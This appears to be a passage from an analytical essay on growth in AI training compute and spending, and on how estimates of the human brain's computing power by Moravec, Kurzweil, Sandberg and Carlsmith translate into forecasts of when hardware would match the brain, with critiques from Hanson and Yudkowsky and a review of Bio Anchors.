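Spending accounts for an even larger share of the growth in the most recent figures. On Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cost here covers both a bigger machine and a longer run, so it combines the last two factors. Multiplying the growth in cost by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance gives 5.2-fold, close to the measured total, and about three quarters of the growth comes from cost. An earlier study, *The rising costs of training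 frontier AI models* (2024), estimated that the cost rose 2.4-fold a year for models up to 2023. The higher recent figure may mean that spending growth has sped up, though the two figures cover different models and years.

A product of steady exponentials is itself a steady exponential, so the steepening around 2010 required a change in at least one factor. The change was in how much computing researchers chose to use, not in price-performance, which did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly once they saw that bigger models worked better. Growth at the frontier then slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018, perhaps because larger runs needed purpose-built clusters. For these frontier models, a hyperbola that accelerates toward infinity fits considerably worse than a plain exponential.

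Pilz and colleagues describe a feedback loop behind the spending. Better hardware produced more capable AI, which attracted users and investors, who paid for more hardware. Kurzweil's equations left out this link from knowledge to resources. They did assume that price-performance improves at a rate proportional to spending on computing, and the recent surge in spending tests that assumption. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. If the assumption were right, the growth rate of price-performance should also have risen about 16-fold, but it stayed near its average since 2016.

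That comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil. Designers began work on the chips of 2025 before most of the money arrived, and AI chips are only part of the world's spending on computing. Some of the effect may not have appeared yet. But even a small fraction of a 16-fold increase would be easy to see within a few years.

### When spending meets the economy

Two of the three factors cannot keep growing at their present rates. Training time should stop first. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g and the company cannot upgrade during the run, a run of length T achieves an amount proportional to

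Te^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses a 3-fold annual gain from better methods and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends the largest runs reach this limit around 2027.

Spending can still grow, but it is nearing a limit. Epoch AI expected the world's spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. The large cloud companies, which pay for most of it, have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If that continued while the world economy grew by 3% a year, AI spending would reach 10% of world output by about 2031. Fortune (2024) quotes a similar warning from the researcher Lennart Heim that by around the mid-2030s, the hardware for a single training run could in theory cost more than US GDP.

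Financing is already tighter. The cloud companies' operating cash flow has grown about 23% a year, according to The Next Web (2026), so the ratio of their spending to cash flow doubles roughly every two years. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that by June five of the companies had raised $255 billion from investors that year, more than twice the total for 2025. Borrowing can cover the difference for some years, but lenders expect revenue to catch up.

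None of this had slowed the largest machines by late 2026. Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated that the leading supercomputer would equal 500,000 H100s in June 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data center in November, Colossus 2 in Memphis, equaled 1.5 million. Power may limit data centers next, as heat and power limited single processors in 2004. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main constraint before money did, because the leading machine would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Power demand was doubling every year, while energy efficiency was improving only 1.34-fold.

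Suppose spending eventually grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and training runs stop getting longer. Training compute then grows at the rate of price-performance plus 0.03, or about 0.43 a year. Its growth slows from 5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, and its doubling time lengthens from 5 months to 19, even if chips keep improving as fast as before.

The change would probably take several years. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so chips less than a year old provided about two thirds of its computing power at the end of that year. If spending then stayed flat and chips kept improving by 49% a year, the stock would still double in the first year, grow 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, ignoring chips that companies retire. Leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together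 used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If their computing kept growing 4-fold a year while the total grew 3-fold, they would have about 80% of it within five years.

After that they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep up 4-fold growth, the world's spending would have to multiply by about 2.7 every year. It would rise from $1 trillion to $19 trillion in three years, about a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

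## What the shape of the curve implies for hardware matching the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when $1,000, rather than a trillion dollars a year, would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Answering that requires an estimate of the brain's computing power and a growth rate for price-performance.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robotics researchers had already written programs that do similar work. About a million nerve fibers run from the retina to the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

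1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The brain-to-retina size ratio of 100,000 is shaky. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, and the brain as 1,500 cubic centimeters. A retina of one square centimeter would make the brain 30,000 times as large, so a ratio of 100,000 requires a retina only about half a centimeter across. Counting neurons gives a ratio of about 1,000, because the retina has 100 million and the brain 100 billion.

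Sandberg brought up the neuron count in the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper but got the direction of the correction wrong. He took the brain to be 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, when that ratio would make it too large by the same factor.

Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can just as easily build one large neuron as two small ones. He accepted that the retina may be atypical, but said this could bias the estimate for the brain in either direction. Vision is so important that evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computation into the retina, which would make the estimate too high. The retina also has to be thin and transparent, which may have kept evolution from finding a better design, in which case the estimate would be too low.

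Moravec's second piece of evidence was chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and the match would be equally consistent with a brain ten times as powerful if Kasparov used one part in 300.

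### Why other estimates are higher

Most other estimates count signals between neurons. They multiply the number of connections by the signals each carries per second and by the operations a computer needs to handle each signal.

Sandberg estimated the processing rate of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS.

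Kurzweil also used 10¹⁶, as the requirement for reproducing what each region of the brain does, to estimate when hardware would match the brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he put the requirement at 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) counted neurons instead of connections and got a range from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

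| Estimate | What it counts | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 10¹⁴ links between columns | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10¹⁴ connections | 100 | 1,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

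The range in the last row is high because it is based on every neuron firing at its maximum rate. Most neurons fire far more slowly. At an average of one signal a second, the same method would give about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, close to Moravec's estimate.

Moravec's estimate is lower mainly because he was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons, not what it would take to simulate each neuron. He told Sandberg that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." His figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, comes to 1,000 per neuron, which he agreed was probably too few to simulate a real one.

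Simulating the brain in more biological detail requires far more computing power. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) quotes a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second from a 2008 study, depending on the level of detail. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶ within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and attributes the spread to disagreement about which events in the brain count as operations.

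For the most thorough survey, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the answer. The first adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The second, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already reproduce. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the Landauer limit to set an upper bound, and the fourth uses the rate at which the brain moves information.

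Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He gave a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He gave the retina method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and may do more than simple programs reproduce. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) adopts 10¹⁵. This is ten times Moravec's estimate and a tenth of Kurzweil's, so the best-known estimates fall within a narrower band than the full range.

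### How the growth rate moves the date

In 1990, according to Moravec, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Doubling every year until 1998 gives 256 MIPS, which agrees well with the Gateway computer's 119 MIPS per $1,000 in 1997. If matching the brain takes B MIPS and price-performance doubles every T years, $1,000 buys enough in the year

1998 + T × log₂(B/256).

The logarithm for Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 18.6, which is the number of doublings still needed. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates, counting one instruction as one FLOP. This conversion is crude, but the error is small compared with the differences between rows.

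| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings from 1998 | T = 1 year | T = 1.5 years | T = 2 years | T = 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 15.3 | 2013 | 2021 | 2029 | 2036 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 18.6 | 2017 | 2026 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's best guess) | 21.9 | 2020 | 2031 | 2042 | 2053 |
| 10¹⁶ (Sandberg, Kurzweil) | 25.2 | 2023 | 2036 | 2048 | 2061 |
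| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 28.5 | 2027 | 2041 | 2055 | 2069 |

Each of these doubling times had some support in the record. Moravec reported the first three for different periods after the war, and two and a half years is close to what researchers later measured for graphics chips. Using his estimate of the brain's computing power, the choice of doubling time moves the date when hardware matches the brain by 27 years.

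A hundredfold error in the brain estimate adds or removes 6.6 doublings. That is 7 years if price-performance doubles every year and 17 years if it doubles every two and a half, so the growth rate matters more than the brain estimate over these ranges. Errors in the two also multiply, because each extra doubling takes longer when growth is slow.

The brain estimate affects the date even less on an accelerating curve. Kurzweil's fitted formula reaches 10¹⁴ in 2017, 10¹⁶ in 2023 and 10¹⁹ in about 2032. His simple and detailed estimates of the brain differ a thousandfold, which delays the date by less than nine years on his curve, compared with twenty years if the doubling time were a constant two years.

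Moravec forecast a later date than his graph implies. He expected hardware matching the brain in the 2020s "at the present rate", but that rate was a doubling every year, which gives 2017. A date in the 2020s corresponds to an average doubling time between 1.2 and 1.7 years. He also wrote that the pace might steepen further, so he probably chose the later date to allow for error, not because he expected growth to slow.

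### What $1,000 buys in 2026

Graphics cards are a good test of these dates, partly because they are very good at filtering images, which the retina also does. Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 at $999 in January 2025. By late October 2026 the price had about doubled, as Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. A month later, Kampman (2026) reported a deal in *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*.

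The table uses Nvidia's peak speeds for the card, excluding a feature that doubles them when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. The last two columns use the November price.

| Length of numbers | Operations per second per $1,000, launch price | Same, at $1,799 | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Shortfall from Kurzweil's 10¹⁷ for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 0.3 times | 3,200-fold |
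| 16 bits | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 times | 800-fold |
| 8 bits | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 times | 400-fold |
| 4 bits | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5 times | 200-fold |

Moravec's forecast for the 2020s has come true for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The card falls short of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by a factor of 2 to 32, depending on the length of the numbers. It doesn't come close to Kurzweil's curve in any format, or even to the 10¹⁶ he expected in 2023.

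The short formats may be the fairer comparison, because synapses are imprecise too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives each synapse 4.7 distinguishable states, but the 2015 study it cites, by Bartol and colleagues, found about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is 4.7 bits. Numbers of 4 to 8 bits can record a connection's strength about that finely, though adding up thousands of signals may take more precision than storing one connection's strength.

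Two adjustments to the price roughly cancel. Moravec used 1997 dollars, and US consumer prices have about doubled since then, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 today, enough for one whole graphics card. But he priced complete computers, so the comparison should also include the cost of the computer that the card runs in.

Recent price rises are contrary to every version of the forecast. Measured from its official launch price, the RTX 5080's performance per dollar has fallen at a rate of 0.32 a year, about as fast as GPU performance per dollar rose from 2006 to 2015. This probably exaggerates the fall, since many early buyers paid more than the official price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. Cheaper cards can be better value, though. The AMD card of 2023 offered 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second per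 $1,000, more than twice what the RTX 5080 offers now.

An ordinary processor with eight cores, running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle in each core, would reach 160,000 MIPS, about 1/600 of Moravec's requirement. Its real capacity is higher because some instructions handle several numbers at once, but not by enough to close the gap. Growth from 256 MIPS in 1998 to this processor corresponds to a doubling every three years, while growth from the same starting point to the graphics card corresponds to a doubling every 1.4 to 1.7 years. The yearly doubling of the 1990s did not continue, and Moravec's date came out right largely because buyers could switch to a different kind of chip and use shorter numbers.

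Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect and one of the 1998 commentators, had argued for such a switch. He suggested adding reprogrammable chips to a desktop computer, as IBM had added special chess chips to Deep Blue, and guessed that $6,000 worth of them would match Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS on other problems too. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, and gave graphics chips as an example. He thought the advantage might not last because ordinary processors tended to catch up, but they have not caught up with graphics chips.

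Memory is much further behind. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses store about a byte each, or 10¹⁴ bytes in all. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 1/6,000 of that. Moravec noted that well-balanced computers had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and that his figures for the brain had the same ratio. By that standard, a machine with enough arithmetic but so little memory would be fast but limited to small programs. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and communication are not bottlenecks, and he warns that a real machine would have to meet the requirements for both.

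### Whether AI follows the hardware

Moravec believed that the pace of AI progress depends on how quickly researchers get faster computers. Progress was slow during the three decades when typical AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, to about 500 MIPS in 1998, and machines began to recognize speech and drive across the country. Chess was a useful comparison because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines throughout. Chess programs improved steadily, from a beginner's rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of moves they could examine rose ten-million-fold.

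Hanson asked whose computers determined how fast AI progressed. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the most powerful computer that any researcher had, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had much more than 1 MIPS before 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

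Moravec had tried a Connection Machine in 1992, but his robot program never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it because the processors spent so long passing data to one another. His desktop workstation gave 20 MIPS. He also considered firing researchers so that those who remained would have more computing power each. He calculated that 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same computing budget would have it in year 14, but could not do enough trial and error in that time.

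This conceded a lot, because it makes progress depend on people as well as machines. Hanson replied that Moravec needed a production function, a formula for how much progress a given mix of researchers and computing yields. In Tadepalli's later formula for AI companies, firing 99 of every 100 researchers while keeping all the computers would cut progress to about a thirteenth.

Hanson also objected that the evidence was selective. Many researchers avoided chess, vision and speech recognition because these fields seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, which faster hardware might not help with. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. When pressed further, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers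 suddenly received vastly more computing power.

Later events support Moravec on this point. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, which takes a lot of computing. Problems limited by knowledge and problems limited by hardware were therefore less distinct than Hanson's colleagues supposed.

Włodzisław Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, argued that a machine needs the right structure as well as speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that made many logical inferences per second, but little came of it. Duch wrote that the right structure was fairly easy to find for chess, harder for the board game go, and harder still for everyday thinking. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. Its brain is only 1,000 times smaller than ours, while the computers used in AI research had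 been a hundred million times too weak.

Go required both a new program design and more computing power, so a faster chess program would not have been enough. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it trained on about 5 million games against itself.

Supercomputers provide a cleaner test of whether hardware is sufficient. In 2006 the fastest one did 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, nearly three times Moravec's requirement, and no humanlike AI followed. The date when the hardware first exists somewhere is therefore a poor forecast of when AI will arrive. This is consistent with Moravec's view, since he expected owners to reserve such machines for physics simulations until the computing power became cheap.

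### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that matching the brain's computing power is the wrong target, because the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building intelligence, and how much computing the task requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody could graph the other two, and not knowing even one of them is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

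Brains and computers also use their resources so differently that equal amounts need not give equal results. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky considers comparisons of computing power no better than comparisons of wattage. He thinks people find them more convincing only because people know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

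He is confident that an intelligent machine could use less computing than the brain does. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once where a chip could do them one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. On this view, estimates of the brain's computing do not set a minimum for machine intelligence. Carlsmith would agree, since he was estimating how much computing would be enough given the right software, not the least that could work.

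Yudkowsky makes his case in an invented dialogue, in which the Moravec character predicts human-level AI in about 2010. That date is unfair to the real Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected brain-equivalent power in a $10 million supercomputer by 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030, and he forecast intelligent machines closer to 2030 than to 2010.

GPT-3's training gives some support to the point about resources. It took about 10²³ operations, which on Moravec's estimate is as many as a human brain performs in 32 years. The resulting model, released in 2020, was impressive but nothing like a 32-year-old person.

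The best answer to Yudkowsky is that computing has been a useful guide even though the comparison is loose. The main test is Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated the training compute needed for human-level AI from several comparisons with biology, then calculated when companies could afford it. The central date was in the 2050s. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that the forecast was right about the importance of computing and fairly close on spending and chip prices, but badly wrong about algorithms. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

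After that correction and some smaller ones, effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently programs use it) grew 10.7-fold a year, not the expected 3.6-fold. A gap of twelve powers of ten takes 22 years to close at the expected rate and 12 years at the actual rate. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, the date moved to 2030.

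The evidence partly supports both sides. The forecast was wrong about researchers' knowledge, the factor Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. But Epoch AI has since graphed it, and Alexander points out that progress has stayed fairly smooth, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected to make such calculations useless.

A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method. Estimating how much computing human-level AI requires is the hard part, and the post says Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that when the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo built on the model, his main improvement was replacing the biological comparisons with his own estimates. Alexander, by contrast, says keeping only the most plausible comparison with the brain barely changes the result.

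That stability is weak evidence that the brain estimate is right, though. When effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, a hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two years, so almost any reasonable estimate would have given a similar date.

Kurzweil's curve continues smoothly for decades after the hardware matches the brain. Yudkowsky also questioned this at a talk in about 2004, asking whether AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people would speed up chip research and break the trend. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep the trend going. This answer is hard to reconcile with his equations, which leave out who does the research. In Solomonoff's model, the arrival of machine researchers bends the curve sharply upward.

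### Data centers and the $1,000 threshold

Companies trained today's strongest AI models in data centers, not on $1,000 machines. Moravec partly foresaw this. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to do the training, and the results to be copied into many cheaper machines. The largest data center of November 2026 has the power of 1.5 million H100 chips, roughly ten million times that of $1,000 worth of RTX 5080.

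Training a model takes far more computing than using it. According to Carlsmith, the image-recognition model ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. At the 16-bit speed in the table, $1,000 worth of graphics card would need about 25 years to repeat the training of GPT-3, even running at its peak throughout. A household machine can therefore match Moravec's estimate for the brain and still be far too slow to train a model like GPT-3 from scratch.

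David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, asked why nobody would spend $20 million or more on a supercomputer for AI when the result could be so valuable. Moravec thought the project would take hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people believed the investment would pay off. He also thought waiting would achieve more than spending, since computers improve exponentially while extra money brings "merely linear increases".

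That reasoning holds only if budgets stay about the same size. Spending $1 billion instead of $1,000 buys a million times as much computing, or about 20 doublings. Moravec's $1,000 machine was only 18.6 doublings short of matching the brain in 1998. Budgets grew exponentially once AI began to attract customers, and companies spent more instead of waiting decades for cheaper chips.

The $1,000 threshold was also stricter than Moravec's argument for it required. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. A $1,000 machine used continuously for three years costs about four cents an hour. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec put the cost of a researcher at $100,000 a year. A $100,000 machine that did the researcher's job would pay for itself within a year, ignoring electricity. Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $100,000 removes 6.6 doublings,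 the same number as cutting the brain estimate a hundredfold. With a doubling time of two years, this moves Moravec's date from 2035 to 2022.

Users do not each need their own machine, because a data center can serve many people with the same chips. Serving one user can also take little arithmetic. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to produce each word or part of a word does about two operations per parameter. At 50 words or word parts a second, that is 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The RTX 5080 can do that much arithmetic, but at one byte per parameter the model takes up 100 gigabytes, six times the card's memory.

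Price-performance still matters in a data center, but a change in its growth rate moves the date much less when budgets are growing than when they are fixed. Suppose AI needs a thousand times as much computing. On a fixed budget, that takes 17 years at the recent growth rate of 0.40 a year and 9 years at the 0.78 of Kurzweil's formula. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of training has, it takes 4.2 years at the slower rate and 3.4 at the faster one. The difference between the two rates shrinks from eight years to less than one.

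Once budgets stop growing so fast, the slope of the price-performance curve matters again. It has always mattered for mobile robots, the machines Moravec most wanted to build, to the extent that they must carry their own computers because they cannot rely on a distant data center to react in time.
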